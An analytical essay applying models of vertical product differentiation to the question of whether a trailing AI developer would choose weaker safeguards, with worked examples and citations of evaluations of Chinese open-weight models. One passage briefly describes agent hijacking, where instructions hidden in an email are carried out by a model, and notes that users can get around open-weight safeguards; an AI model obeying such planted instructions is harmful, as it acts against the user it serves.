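# Why a second firm may choose lower quality, and whether a trailing AI developer would choose weaker safeguards

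## Quality, price and the order of decisions

Products are vertically differentiated when all buyers rank them the same way, so that at equal prices everyone would take the better one. Economists have modelled this since the late 1970s, in part to explain why competing firms sell goods of unequal quality when each could make the better one. Shaked and Sutton's well-known paper *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) argues that two firms free to choose their quality will choose different levels, because products that are alike compete only on price.

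An AI developer that trails the leader has a similar choice. It can match the leader's safeguards, meaning the training, testing, filters and monitoring a developer uses to reduce harm from its model, or it can sell a cheaper product with fewer of them. If the economic result carries over, the trailing developer might choose weaker safeguards even when it could afford strong ones.

Developers already sell models that trail the leaders and have weaker safeguards. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, a US model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often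 than the US models in the test, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, it was more cost-efficient than the US model GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher depending on the task.

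None of this proves that either company took a low-quality position, meaning that it deliberately chose to sell lower quality at a lower price when it could have offered higher quality. A developer may have weak safeguards because it lacks the money or staff for better ones, or because it never gave them much thought. The economic models are about deliberate choices of lower quality.

### Buyers who agree on what is better but not on what it is worth

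If two phones differ only in memory and have the same price, hardly anyone will buy the one with less. Economists call this vertical differentiation, and *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) includes extra memory among its examples. If the phones differ only in colour, some buyers will choose red and others blue at the same price. This is horizontal differentiation, and Nilssen's *Product differentiation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, gives colour, taste and the location of a shop as examples. The maker of the blue phone can charge as much as its rival, but the maker of the phone with less memory has to charge less or hardly anyone will buy it.

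The usual way to write this down goes back to Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*. A buyer who pays price p for one unit of a product of quality s gains

U = θs − p

where θ is the buyer's taste for quality, the amount he or she will pay for one more unit of it. Each buyer takes one unit of whichever product gives the larger gain, or buys nothing, which gives a gain of zero. All buyers have a positive θ, so all of them prefer more quality to less. They differ in how large θ is, and so in how much extra they will pay. The reason need not be taste in the ordinary sense. Shaked and Sutton's buyers have identical tastes and differ only in income, and the richer ones will give up more money for the better product.

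In a hypothetical market, the leader sells a product of quality 7 for $42, and the trailing firm sells one of quality 4 for $12.

| Buyer's θ | Gain from the leader's product | Gain from the laggard's product | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 140 − 42 = 98 | 80 − 12 = 68 | Buys from the leader |
| 6 | 42 − 42 = 0 | 24 − 12 = 12 | Buys from the laggard |
| 2 | 14 − 42 = −28 | 8 − 12 = −4 | Buys nothing |

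Two borderline buyers divide the market. Write H for the higher-quality product and L for the lower. The buyer who is indifferent between the cheap product and no product has θ = p_L / s_L, here 12/4 = 3. The buyer who is indifferent between the two products has

θ = (p_H − p_L) / (s_H − s_L)

which here is 30/3 = 10. Suppose there are 2,400 buyers with tastes spread evenly from 0 to 24, so 100 buyers for each unit of θ. The leader then sells to the 1,400 with θ above 10, the laggard to the 700 between 3 and 10, and 300 people buy nothing. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024) uses the same pair of borderline buyers to split customers between two firms whose machine-learning models differ in quality, so the step from phones to AI models is not a new one.

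To stay in business, the laggard must charge less than the leader per unit of quality, not just a lower price, as Nilssen's condition for both firms to sell implies. In the example, the leader charges $6 per unit of quality and the laggard $3. If the laggard raised its price to $30, its product would still be $12 cheaper than the leader's, but it would have no customers, because everyone willing to pay $30 for quality 4 would be better off paying $42 for quality 7.

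This market is uncovered because 300 people buy nothing. If the lowest θ were 3 or more, everyone would buy at these prices and the market would be covered. In a covered market the laggard can win customers only by taking them from the leader, whereas in an uncovered one it can also sell to people who would otherwise buy nothing. For AI, this affects the amount of harm as well as profits, since a cheap model with few safeguards might draw users away from a safer model or reach people who would otherwise have used no model.

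A firm without competitors can also sell a cheap, inferior product. Mussa and Rosen found that a monopolist profits from lowering the quality it offers to buyers with a small θ, because this makes the cheap version less tempting to buyers with a large θ, who can then be charged more for the good version. A developer that sells a large model and a stripped-down one may be doing this. The laggard's motive instead comes from its rival's prices.

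### The price war between identical products

Suppose two firms sell exactly the same thing. Each has a unit cost of $10, which it pays for every unit sold, and there are 1,000 buyers who always choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both firms charge $20, each sells 500 units and earns $5,000. If one cuts its price to $19, it gets all 1,000 buyers and earns $9,000, while the other earns nothing. The other can then earn $8,000 by charging $18. The same reasoning applies at every price above cost. Even when both firms charge $11 and earn $500 each, one can raise its profit to $900 by cutting its price to $10.90. The cutting stops at $10, where neither firm makes a profit. A firm that charged less would lose money on each sale, and a firm that charged more would lose all its customers.

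The two firms may well lose money. A firm pays its development cost once, whatever its sales, so that cost does not affect the price it charges. If each firm had spent $3,000 to develop its product, each would now be $3,000 out of pocket, and neither could recover the money by charging more. The result is the same however good the products are, as long as they are equal in quality and unit cost.

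Economists name this price war after Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who described it in 1883 in a review of a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot had imagined two owners of identical mineral springs. Bertrand objected that if only one owner lowered his price, he would "attract all the buyers and thus double his revenue". *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) shows that the textbook "Bertrand model" is a later reading of that passage. Bertrand himself complained that Cournot's problem had no solution, because he saw no limit to the fall in prices. He thought the owners would do best to agree on a common price.

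Few real pairs of competitors cut their prices all the way to cost. Some cannot supply the whole market, some have loyal customers, and some hold back because they expect to compete again. Still, the pressure on prices is strongest when buyers see no difference between the products, and offering different levels of quality is one way to reduce it. Barigozzi and Ma (2018) call using differentiated products to soften price competition a basic principle of the field.

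### Quality first, price second

In the standard model, each firm first chooses its quality. Both then see what the other has chosen, and each sets its price. Shaked and Sutton, who add an earlier decision about whether to enter the market, justify the order by how hard each decision is to undo. A firm can change its price at will, but it has to modify its production facilities to change its product.

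An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each firm, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. In the earlier example, the leader's price of $42 and the laggard's price of $12 form an equilibrium, given qualities of 7 and 4 and a unit cost of zero. The laggard earns $8,400 at $12 and would earn about $8,340 at $11 or $13. The leader earns $58,800 and would also earn less if it changed its price.

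When decisions come in sequence, this definition is too broad because it allows outcomes that rest on empty threats. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates the problem with a monopolist who earns 300 while alone in the market and a newcomer who would have to pay 10 to enter. If the newcomer enters and the monopolist tolerates it, the newcomer earns 40 and the monopolist 50. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the newcomer loses 10 and the monopolist earns 0. The definition allows an outcome in which the newcomer stays out because the monopolist threatens a price war. A newcomer who believes the threat does best to stay out, and the monopolist loses nothing by planning a war it never has to start. But once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist would not fight, because it would earn 50 by tolerating the newcomer and 0 by fighting. Economists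 therefore look for a perfect equilibrium, in which the firms' plans are also an equilibrium in every part of the game that might remain to be played.

To find one, we work backwards. For each pair of qualities the firms might have chosen, we work out the prices that would follow and the profits at those prices. Then we ask which quality a firm would choose in the first step if it foresaw all this. Suppose that in the invented market the leader has quality 7 and the laggard can choose 7 or 4. If the laggard chooses 7, the products are identical, the price war follows and it earns nothing. If it chooses 4, it earns $8,400. It therefore chooses 4, and would do so even if quality 7 cost nothing extra to develop. A plan to match the leader's quality and share the market at a profitable price has the same flaw as the monopolist's threat, because when the time came to set prices, each firm would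 gain by undercutting the other.

This order of decisions seems right for safeguards that training builds into the model, because training takes far longer than changing prices, which a developer can do in a day. It seems to suit filters added around a finished model less well. CAISI distinguishes these system-level safeguards from model-level ones, and it switched them off when it tested the capabilities of US models, which suggests that a developer can easily detach them. If a trailing developer can tighten or loosen its filters almost as fast as it changes its prices, its lower level of safeguards is not much of a commitment, and the leader has less reason to price as though the gap will last. A developer that releases open weights cannot recall or improve the copies people have already downloaded, so its choice is unusually final. But CAISI points out that users who run the model themselves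 can get around its safeguards, so the developer does not fully control their level.

### What it would take for safeguards to count as quality

Applying these models to AI safety means treating safeguards as the quality s. This requires that buyers can see the safeguards, want more of them, and differ in how much they will pay for them. These assumptions need testing, and there are reasons to doubt each.

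The simplest condition is that buyers can see the quality. A phone buyer can read the amount of memory on the box. Z.ai published no results on safeguards benchmarks for GLM-5.2, so a buyer who wanted to compare its safeguards with those of other models had to run tests or wait about three weeks for CAISI's. The s in the formula is the quality that buyers believe they are getting. If they cannot tell strong safeguards from weak ones, a developer cannot charge more for strong ones, and choosing weak ones does not reduce the price competition a laggard faces, because buyers see no difference between its safeguards and the leader's.

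Whether buyers want stronger safeguards depends on whom the safeguards protect. Some protect the buyer, such as those against agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in, say, an email, and a model handling the buyer's mail carries them out. CAISI found that no publicly available attack of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2, although it withstood attacks tailored to it less well than closed US models did. Almost any business would probably take more of this protection at the same price, so resistance to hijacking looks like quality in the economist's sense.

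Refusing to answer dangerous biology questions mainly protects people other than the buyer. The buyer may value these refusals indirectly, out of concern for liability or reputation, but may also lose out when the model refuses a legitimate question. Hacking tasks show the difficulty more clearly. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks on which CAISI tested its willingness to develop software exploits, and a security firm with honest uses for such work might pay more for a model that will do it. If some buyers want stricter models and others want looser ones, strictness is a matter of taste, and neither kind of model is higher quality. But if nearly all buyers want looser models, a trailing developer that drops its safeguards raises the quality of its product as buyers judge it.

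Both firms can make sales only if buyers differ enough in what they will pay. In Nilssen's version, where tastes are spread evenly and both firms have the same unit costs, the largest θ must be more than twice the smallest. Otherwise price competition is so intense that the leader serves everyone.

In the extreme case, θ is zero and no buyer will pay anything for safeguards. Buyers then treat two equally capable models as identical even if their safeguards differ, so the price war still breaks out. A laggard could still profit from weaker safeguards if they lowered its unit cost, because it could price just under the leader's cost and take the whole market. But the leader would then have the same reason to cut its own safeguards, whereas in the models of vertical differentiation it gains by keeping its quality high.

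## Why two firms choose different qualities

The laggard in the earlier example could choose only quality 7 or quality 4, and the choice was easy because 7 led to a price war. A real firm could also choose a quality in between, such as 6.9. Shaked and Sutton proved that a second firm free to pick any quality up to the leader's will still choose a lower one, even when better quality costs nothing. To prove this, they needed to know what prices two firms would charge at every possible pair of qualities, so they built on a model published three years earlier.

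### Prices when the qualities are fixed

*Price competition, quality and income disparities* (Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) models two firms selling fairly close substitutes of unequal quality. Production costs nothing, and customers have the same tastes but different incomes. The firms cannot change the quality of their products, so they compete only on price. The outcome depends on how much incomes vary and how much the products differ in quality.

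Wauthy (1996), in *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, restates the result with the taste for quality θ in place of income. As in Nilssen's version, the highest θ must be more than twice the lowest, or the laggard cannot find a customer even at a price of zero. If it is only moderately higher than that, both firms sell and the market is covered. The prices are then

p_L = (θ_max − 2θ_min)/3 × (s_H − s_L)

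p_H = (2θ_max − θ_min)/3 × (s_H − s_L)

Both prices are proportional to the quality gap. If tastes vary more widely still, the people with the lowest θ buy nothing, as in the earlier example with prices of $42 and $12. In a range between the covered and uncovered cases, the laggard charges exactly what the least interested buyer is willing to pay.

The laggard's business therefore depends on differences among buyers. *Product Quality, Income Inequality and Market Structure* (Chatterjee and Raychaudhuri, 2004) summarises what the 1979 model implies about incomes. A rise in average income helps both firms at first, but beyond some level it stops helping the laggard, because its customers can now afford the better product. If incomes become equal enough, the cheaper product disappears from the market.

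### Revenue at every pair of qualities

Shaked and Sutton kept the assumption that buyers differ in income, but let the firms choose their qualities before their prices. In their model, a buyer with income y who pays p for quality s gets a benefit of s × (y − p). A buyer who purchases nothing gets s_0 × y, where s_0 is lower than the quality of any product on sale. Because quality multiplies the income a buyer has left after paying, richer buyers will pay more for the same improvement.

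Incomes are spread evenly from a to b, with one buyer for each dollar. The buyer who is indifferent between the two products has an income of

y* = (s_H p_H − s_L p_L) / (s_H − s_L)

Everyone with income above y* buys from the leader. If everyone else buys from the laggard, the leader's revenue is p_H × (b − y*) and the laggard's is p_L × (y* − a). With no costs, profit equals revenue.

Shaked and Sutton assume that b is more than twice a, so that the laggard has customers, but less than four times a, because a wider spread might leave room for a third product. Within this range, competition between the two best products pushes their prices so low that even the poorest buyer would not take a third, inferior product for free. Everyone also buys something.

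When the two qualities are close, the laggard has to charge less than the poorest buyer would be willing to pay. At the equilibrium prices, the revenues are

R_L = ((b − 2a)/3)² × (s_H − s_L)/s_L

R_H = ((2b − a)/3)² × (s_H − s_L)/s_H

When the qualities are further apart, the laggard charges the poorest buyer's maximum, a × (s_L − s_0)/s_L, and the formulas become

R_L = ½ a [b − a(V + 1)] × (s_L − s_0)/s_L

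R_H = ¼ [b + a(V − 1)]² × (s_H − s_L)/s_H

Here V = (s_H − s_0)/(s_H − s_L), which grows as the two qualities get closer. The first pair of formulas applies when V is at least (a + b)/3a, and the second pair applies when V is smaller.

Suppose monthly incomes run from $600 to $1,800, which gives 1,200 buyers and makes b three times a. Buying nothing counts as quality 1, and the leader sells the best possible product, which has quality 3. If the laggard chooses quality 1.5, V is 2/1.5, or 4/3. The threshold is 2,400/1,800, also 4/3, so this case lies on the border and both pairs of formulas give the same revenues. The laggard earns 200² × 1.5/1.5 = $40,000 and the leader earns 1,000² × 1.5/3 = $500,000.

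These figures are based on prices of $200 and $500 and a dividing income of $800. A buyer with that income gets 1.5 × 600 = 900 from the cheap product and 3 × 300 = 900 from the good one. The table shows what happens if the laggard chooses a different quality while the leader stays at 3.

| Laggard's quality | Laggard's price | Laggard's customers | Laggard's revenue | Leader's price | Leader's revenue |
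|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $100 | 267 | $26,667 | $560 | $522,667 |
| 1.5 | $200 | 200 | $40,000 | $500 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $100 | 200 | $20,000 | $333 | $333,333 |
| 2.4 | $50 | 200 | $10,000 | $200 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $0 | Any split | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With these numbers, a quality of 1.5 is the laggard's best choice, even counting qualities not in the table. If it chose 2.4, its product would be 60% better, but it would sell to the same 200 people at a quarter of the price.

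### The proof

The proof relies mainly on two facts about revenue. The first, Lemma 3 in the paper, is that the firm with the better product earns more. The leader charges the higher price in equilibrium, but it could always lower its price to match the laggard's. Every buyer would then choose the better product, so the leader would sell more units than the laggard had been selling, at the same price, and earn more than the laggard did. The leader's equilibrium price must bring in at least as much as matching the laggard's price would. In the example, the leader could sell to all 1,200 buyers at $200 and take in $240,000, six times the laggard's revenue, but it earns even more by charging $500.

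By Lemma 4, both firms earn more when the better product improves. The laggard gains without changing its own product because a wider quality gap lets both firms charge more. If the laggard stays at 1.5 while the leader moves from 2 to 3, the leader's revenue rises from $250,000 to $500,000 and the laggard's from $13,333 to $40,000. When the qualities are close, the lemma follows directly from the formulas, since both fractions grow with s_H. When they are further apart, Shaked and Sutton get the same result by differentiating the revenues.

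If the leader's quality is fixed and the laggard matches it, the price war leaves both with nothing. At any quality between s_0 and the leader's, the laggard earns something. Its revenue changes continuously with its quality, so revenue must peak at a quality strictly below the leader's. That quality is the laggard's best reply from below.

In Proposition 1, the leader chooses the highest possible quality, and the laggard chooses the quality up to that maximum that earns it the most in response. The laggard therefore cannot earn more by changing its quality. By Lemma 4, the leader would earn less if it lowered its quality but stayed above the laggard, and it would earn nothing if it matched the laggard.

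That leaves the possibility that the leader drops below the laggard. Suppose it moves from 3 to 1.2 while its rival stays at 1.5.

- It now has the worse product and earns $10,000.
- With the same product, it would earn more against a rival at 3, by Lemma 4. The figure is $26,667.
- Against a rival at 3, the most it could earn from below is $40,000, with quality 1.5.
- A firm at 3 earns more than its rival at 1.5, by Lemma 3. This is the $500,000 the leader was earning before it moved.

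Each amount is larger than the one before, so the leader was better off at its original quality. The same comparisons hold for any numbers that satisfy the assumptions. The two firms' qualities are different, and neither firm can gain by changing its own.

### Why a better product can earn the laggard less

When the laggard improves its product, buyers are willing to pay more for it. But the improvement also makes the two products more similar, and the leader lowers its price in response. Whether the laggard's profit rises depends on which effect is larger.

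Sun (2016), in *Monopolistic competition and product differentiation*, writes the two effects as parts of a derivative for firms choosing locations along a street. The same can be done for quality when the two products are close:

dR_L/ds_L = ∂R_L/∂s_L + (∂R_L/∂p_H) × (dp_H/ds_L)

The first term is positive because a better product increases the laggard's revenue if the leader's price stays the same. The second is negative because the leader responds by cutting its price, which reduces the laggard's revenue. The laggard's own price does not appear because it is already at the most profitable level, where a small change makes almost no difference to revenue.

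Suppose the laggard in the example raises its quality from 1.5 to 2 and both prices stay at $200 and $500. Buyers with incomes up to $1,100 now prefer the laggard's product, so it has 500 customers instead of 200, and its revenue rises from $40,000 to $100,000. But the leader would now earn more by cutting its price from $500 to about $367, which would leave the laggard with only 100 customers. The laggard then has to cut its price too, which gives the leader a reason to cut again. The cuts stop when the laggard charges $100 and the leader $333, because neither firm can then gain by changing its price. The laggard now earns $20,000, half of what it earned with the worse product.

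At very low qualities, however, the laggard gains by improving. If it raises its quality from 1.2 to 1.5, the leader's price falls only from $560 to $500, while the laggard can double its own price because the poorest buyer now gets much more from the product. So the laggard has a reason to keep its quality well below the leader's, but not to sell a product that is barely better than nothing.

*On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) shows the same balance with two shops on a road. All the houses are on one stretch of the road, and zoning rules keep both shops beyond one end of it. The same shop is therefore nearer to every resident, which makes nearness a form of quality. A trip costs c per unit of distance plus d times the distance squared. One shop opens right at the edge of the houses. The other could open next door at no extra cost, but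 it opens further along the road, at a distance of (2d − c)/(3d) times the length of the inhabited stretch. If c is zero, this is two thirds of that length. Moving closer would make price competition harsher, and moving further away would make it harder to attract the rival's customers. If c is at least twice d, the more distant shop cannot make a profit anywhere.

Barigozzi and Ma (2018), in *Product differentiation with multiple qualities*, find a similar pair of effects in a more general model in which better products cost more to make. The first, which they call the Spence effect, leads each firm to choose the quality best suited to buyers who are undecided between the two firms. Both firms face the same undecided buyers, so this effect alone would lead them to choose the same quality. The second, the price-reaction effect, is the influence of a firm's quality on its rival's price, and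 it can lead the firms to choose different qualities.

A trailing AI developer's incentive to match the leader's safeguards depends partly on whether the leader would respond by cutting prices. If the leader keeps its prices the same, the trailing developer benefits from a better product, provided buyers value the safeguards, and avoids the loss that makes matching unprofitable in the economic model. The leader would cut its prices only if customers began to treat the two developers' products as closer substitutes.

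### Where the result could fail

The result fails if prices cannot move. Suppose a regulator required both firms in the example to charge $300. Nobody would buy the worse product at the same price as the better one, so both firms would choose quality 3, split the market and earn $180,000 each. Sun describes a similar result for firms choosing locations at fixed prices, where both end up in the middle of the street. His example is similar television programmes in the same time slot. Two developers that give their chatbots away are in much the same position, at least for users who pay nothing, because lower quality cannot keep the price up when it is fixed at zero.

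The equilibrium also depends on the upper limit on quality. If the laggard stayed at 1.5 in the example, the leader's revenue would keep rising towards $810,000 as its quality increased, without reaching that amount. With no upper limit, the leader could always earn more by raising its quality further, so it would have no best choice and there would be no equilibrium.

The limit on quality also explains why the second firm stays behind. Suppose the leader had stopped at quality 2 although 3 was possible. The second firm could earn at most $24,000 by staying below 2 but $333,333 by going to 3, so it would overtake the leader. The theory therefore predicts deliberate low quality only when the leader is already as good as it can be, or when overtaking it is too difficult or expensive. The leading AI developers keep improving their models, so for them the limit must mean the best anyone can do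 at the time. It is less clear that any developer has reached such a limit on safeguards.

Assuming that quality is free makes Shaked and Sutton's proof more striking, even though it may look like their weakest assumption. It rules out saving money as a reason to choose lower quality. The second firm in their model still chooses lower quality, so price competition must be the only reason. The theory is hard to test on real companies because a developer that chose weak safeguards just to save money would sell the same product as one that chose them to avoid price competition.

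Costs can also change who earns more. Sun notes that the leader's higher profit depends on quality costing nothing to produce. *Vertical differentiation, product innovation, and dynamic competition* describes a market in which one firm pays for innovation while the other doesn't but benefits from the growing quality gap, as Lemma 4 would suggest. The firm that doesn't innovate can end up with the higher profit, partly because it avoids that cost.

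If better quality raises the cost of every unit, buyers may no longer agree on which product they want. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, imagine each product selling at its unit cost. Everyone still chooses the better product if that cost rises slowly with quality, but some buyers prefer the cheaper one if it rises quickly. The lower-quality firm then has customers even when competition pushes prices down to cost.

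The number of firms matters, because with three firms and the same range of incomes, all of them earn nothing in equilibrium. The assumption that incomes are evenly spread seems to be mostly a convenience. Benassi, Chirco and Colombo (2019), in *Vertical differentiation beyond the uniform distribution*, prove that an equilibrium with two different qualities exists for a wide range of distributions of θ, including the normal distribution. They assume that the lowest θ is zero, so some people always buy nothing. Their conditions do not cover the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe the highest incomes.

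### Which firm becomes the leader

The proof shows that one firm takes the top quality and the other a lower one, but it does not determine which firm takes which, because swapping the firms also gives an equilibrium. Shaked and Sutton say in a note that this question is "outside the scope of this type of model". Sun's lecture notes avoid the question by supposing that "for some reason" firm 1 has to set the lower quality.

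Both firms would rather lead, because in the example the leader earns more than twelve times as much as the laggard. But they choose their qualities at the same time, so if each chose 3 in the hope that the other would choose 1.5, they would end up in the price war they both wanted to avoid. A second firm does best with lower quality only if it expects the other firm to choose high quality.

In AI, a developer's history may determine who leads in capability, because a company that is months behind cannot simply decide to be ahead, but that history does not determine who leads in safeguards. If safeguards were the quality that buyers paid for, the economic model would be as consistent with the less capable developer having the stronger safeguards as with the more capable one having them.

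## How far below the leader the second firm goes

Shaked and Sutton proved that the second firm chooses a lower quality than the leader, but not how much lower. The gap depends on how widely buyers differ in their taste for quality. Choi and Shin (1992) showed in *A Comment on a Model of Vertical Product Differentiation* that if tastes are spread evenly from zero upwards and quality costs nothing, the second firm does best with four sevenths of the leader's quality. It then charges two sevenths of the leader's price. The invented market with qualities of 7 and 4 and prices of $42 and $12 was an example.

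### Where four sevenths comes from

To keep the numbers simple, let the leader's quality and the highest θ both be 1, and let the laggard's quality be s. Each firm's sales are then its share of all potential buyers. *Vertical Differentiation and the Distribution of Income* (Benassi, Chirco and Colombo, 2005) works through the steps in a form that includes this case.

The two borderline buyers determine who buys what. The leader sells to everyone above the first, and the laggard to everyone between the two:

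Leader's sales = 1 − (p_H − p_L)/(1 − s)

Laggard's sales = (p_H − p_L)/(1 − s) − p_L/s

Each firm multiplies its sales by its price and looks for the price that earns the most, given what the other charges. This gives

p_H = (1 − s + p_L)/2

p_L = s × p_H/2

The second line means that the laggard always charges half as much as the leader per unit of quality, however good or bad its product is. Solving the two together gives the equilibrium prices:

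p_H = 2(1 − s)/(4 − s)

p_L = s(1 − s)/(4 − s)

At these prices the leader sells to 2/(4 − s) of potential buyers and the laggard to 1/(4 − s), so the leader always has twice as many customers. Profits are

R_H = 4(1 − s)/(4 − s)²

R_L = s(1 − s)/(4 − s)²

The slope of the laggard's profit is (4 − 7s)/(4 − s)³. It is positive while s is below 4/7 and negative above it, so profit peaks at s = 4/7.

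| Laggard's quality | Laggard's price | Laggard's profit | Leader's price | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.011 | 0.421 | 0.222 |
| 4/7 | 0.071 | 0.021 (1/48) | 0.250 | 0.146 (7/48) |
| 0.9 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second firm whose quality is 0.9 times the leader's earns less than half of what it would earn at 4/7. Its share of potential buyers rises from 29% to 32%, but its price falls by more than half because the leader cuts its own price by about three quarters.

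Any quality between 42% and 71% of the leader's earns the second firm at least 90% of its maximum profit, so a firm that misjudged the market somewhat would lose little. I would therefore not expect real firms to cluster at 57%, even in a market that fitted every assumption. A firm would lose much more by coming very close to the leader's quality.

The fraction refers to quality as buyers value it. At 4/7, each buyer would pay four sevenths as much for the laggard's product as for the leader's. A model that scores 57% as high as the leader's on a benchmark could be worth almost as much to buyers, or almost nothing.

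### Who buys the cheaper product

Without the laggard, its customers might have bought from the leader or bought nothing. To tell which, we need to know what the leader would charge if it were alone. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) gives the formula for that price. If the unit cost is zero and the least keen buyer places no value on quality, the price is half of what the keenest buyer would pay, and half of all potential buyers pay it.

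In the invented market, with 2,400 buyers and θ running from 0 to 24, a leader with quality 7 would charge $84 if it had no competitor. When the second firm enters with quality 4, the leader halves its price to $42.

| Buyer's θ | Number of buyers | Leader alone, at $84 | Leader at $42, laggard at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 | 1,200 | Buy from the leader | Buy from the leader |
| 10 to 12 | 200 | Buy nothing | Buy from the leader |
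| 3 to 10 | 700 | Buy nothing | Buy from the laggard |
| 0 to 3 | 300 | Buy nothing | Buy nothing |

All 700 of the laggard's customers would have bought nothing if the leader were the only seller. The leader also gains 200 customers, which raises its share of potential buyers from 1/2 to 7/12, while the laggard sells to another 7/24. But the leader's profit falls from $100,800 to $58,800.

The answer changes if the leader would have charged $42 anyway, perhaps because another strong competitor kept its price down. Without the laggard, everyone with θ above 6 would have bought the better product. That includes 400 of the laggard's 700 customers, so four sevenths of them would be switchers and the rest new buyers. Whether a cheaper product draws people away from a better one therefore depends on what the better one would have cost without it.

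A leader with no rival would not have sold the cheaper product itself. In Moresi and Schwartz's model, when some people buy nothing and tastes are evenly spread, a monopolist's gain from adding a lower-quality product depends on the two products' unit costs and falls to zero as those costs do. The monopolist loses money whenever someone who would have bought the better product buys the cheaper one instead, and without a saving on unit cost, nothing offsets that loss. The laggard has no such sales to protect, so it earns $8,400 from a product that would have added nothing to the leader's profit.

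### Harm to other people

Low quality may hurt people other than the buyer. Total harm then depends on both how harmful each product is and how many people use it. *Pollution Linked to Consumption* (Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero, 1996) models two firms whose products pollute when used, and buyers who will pay more for the cleaner one. In equilibrium, the cleaner firm sells twice as many units as the dirtier one, as the leader does here. The cleaner firm can therefore cause more pollution in total, even though each of its units pollutes less.

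Suppose each of the leader's customers causes one unit of harm to others and each of the laggard's causes three. A lone leader charging $84 has 1,200 customers, who cause 1,200 units. With the laggard in the market, the leader's customers cause 1,400 units and the laggard's cause 2,100, for a total of 3,500. All of the increase comes from people who previously bought nothing. If the leader would have charged $42 even without the laggard, harm would have been 1,800 units, and the increase would be 1,700, about half from new buyers and half from people who switched from the leader.

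Both calculations assume that people who buy nothing do no harm. Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero note that these people may instead use an ordinary version of the product, as in the Spanish paper market, where two big firms competed in recycled paper and many others sold regular paper. Suppose the 1,200 people who buy nothing when the leader is alone use a free alternative that causes five units of harm per person. Total harm is then 7,200 units with the leader alone, and the laggard's arrival reduces it to 5,000. For AI, the free alternative might be an old open-weight model without any filters. A cheap model with mediocre safeguards would reduce harm if it replaced that model, but would add harm if its users would otherwise have used no model at all.

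Making the laggard improve its product does not always reduce total harm either. When the laggard's product improves, both firms cut their prices, which brings in more users. Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero (2002), in *Environmental policy in a green market*, find that a limit on emissions per unit makes both products cleaner but raises total emissions, because both firms sell more. In the 1996 version, total emissions rise only if cleaner technology is expensive enough.

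When quality is free, the condition is simpler. Let a be the harm from each customer of the leader, and a + b the harm from each user of a product with no quality at all, with harm falling in a straight line between the two. Adding up both firms' customers gives

Total harm per potential buyer = (3a + b(1 − s))/(4 − s)

Total harm falls as the laggard improves if b is larger than a, and rises if a is larger. So a better laggard reduces total harm only if the worst product is more than twice as harmful as the leader's. Safeguards that prevent most misuse would meet that condition, but safeguards that prevent only a third of it would not, and forcing the laggard to adopt those would increase total harm by attracting more users.

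### Buyers who are more alike

So far the least interested buyer has had a θ of zero. If everyone cares at least somewhat about quality, the laggard's best choice can be quite different. What matters is r, the highest θ divided by the lowest. Wauthy worked out the best choice for every r, again with free quality and evenly spread tastes. If r is 2 or less, the leader takes the whole market. Above that, the laggard's best quality, as a fraction of the leader's, is

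- (r − 2)/(r + 1) for r between 2 and 5
- 1 − 1/√(r − 1) for r between 5 and about 8.66
- 4/7 for any larger r

| r | Laggard's quality | Laggard's share of buyers | Share who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 17% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 22% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 25% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 31% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 32% | 3% |

The example with incomes from $600 to $1,800 fits this pattern. In that example, r was 3, and the laggard chose 1.5, a quarter of the way from 1 (buying nothing) to the leader's 3.

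When r is between 2 and 5, everyone buys, and the laggard's share of buyers does not depend on its quality. It can therefore lower its quality without losing customers, and the wider gap between its product and the leader's lets it charge more. Suppose the leader has quality 1 and buyers' θ runs from $10 to $30. A laggard with quality 0.4 can charge only $2, although its least interested customer would pay $4. If it lowers its quality to 0.25, it can charge $2.50 and still sell to one buyer in six. It has no reason to go lower, because its least interested customer will now pay at most $2.50, and reducing quality further would force it to lower its price.

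If θ runs from $10 to $40 instead, the laggard can charge $4 at quality 0.4, which is the most the customer with the lowest θ will pay. It reaches that limit much sooner and lowers its quality no further. The laggard chooses a lower quality when buyers are more alike, because the leader then needs only a small price cut to win over customers who value quality almost as much as its own do. This keeps the laggard's price low until the gap between the products is wide.

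Between 5 and 8.66, the laggard charges exactly what the least interested buyer will pay. It could keep its quality a little higher without losing any customers, but lowering it prompts the leader to raise its price, which sends more customers to the laggard. The revenue from those customers exceeds what the laggard loses by earning less per sale.

When the ratio r is about 8.66, two choices earn the second firm the same profit. It can offer a quality of 0.64 at a price that keeps everyone in the market, or a quality of 4/7 at a price that loses the least interested 1%. When r is larger, it prefers the lower quality, and further increases in r don't affect its choice because the least interested people are already not its customers.

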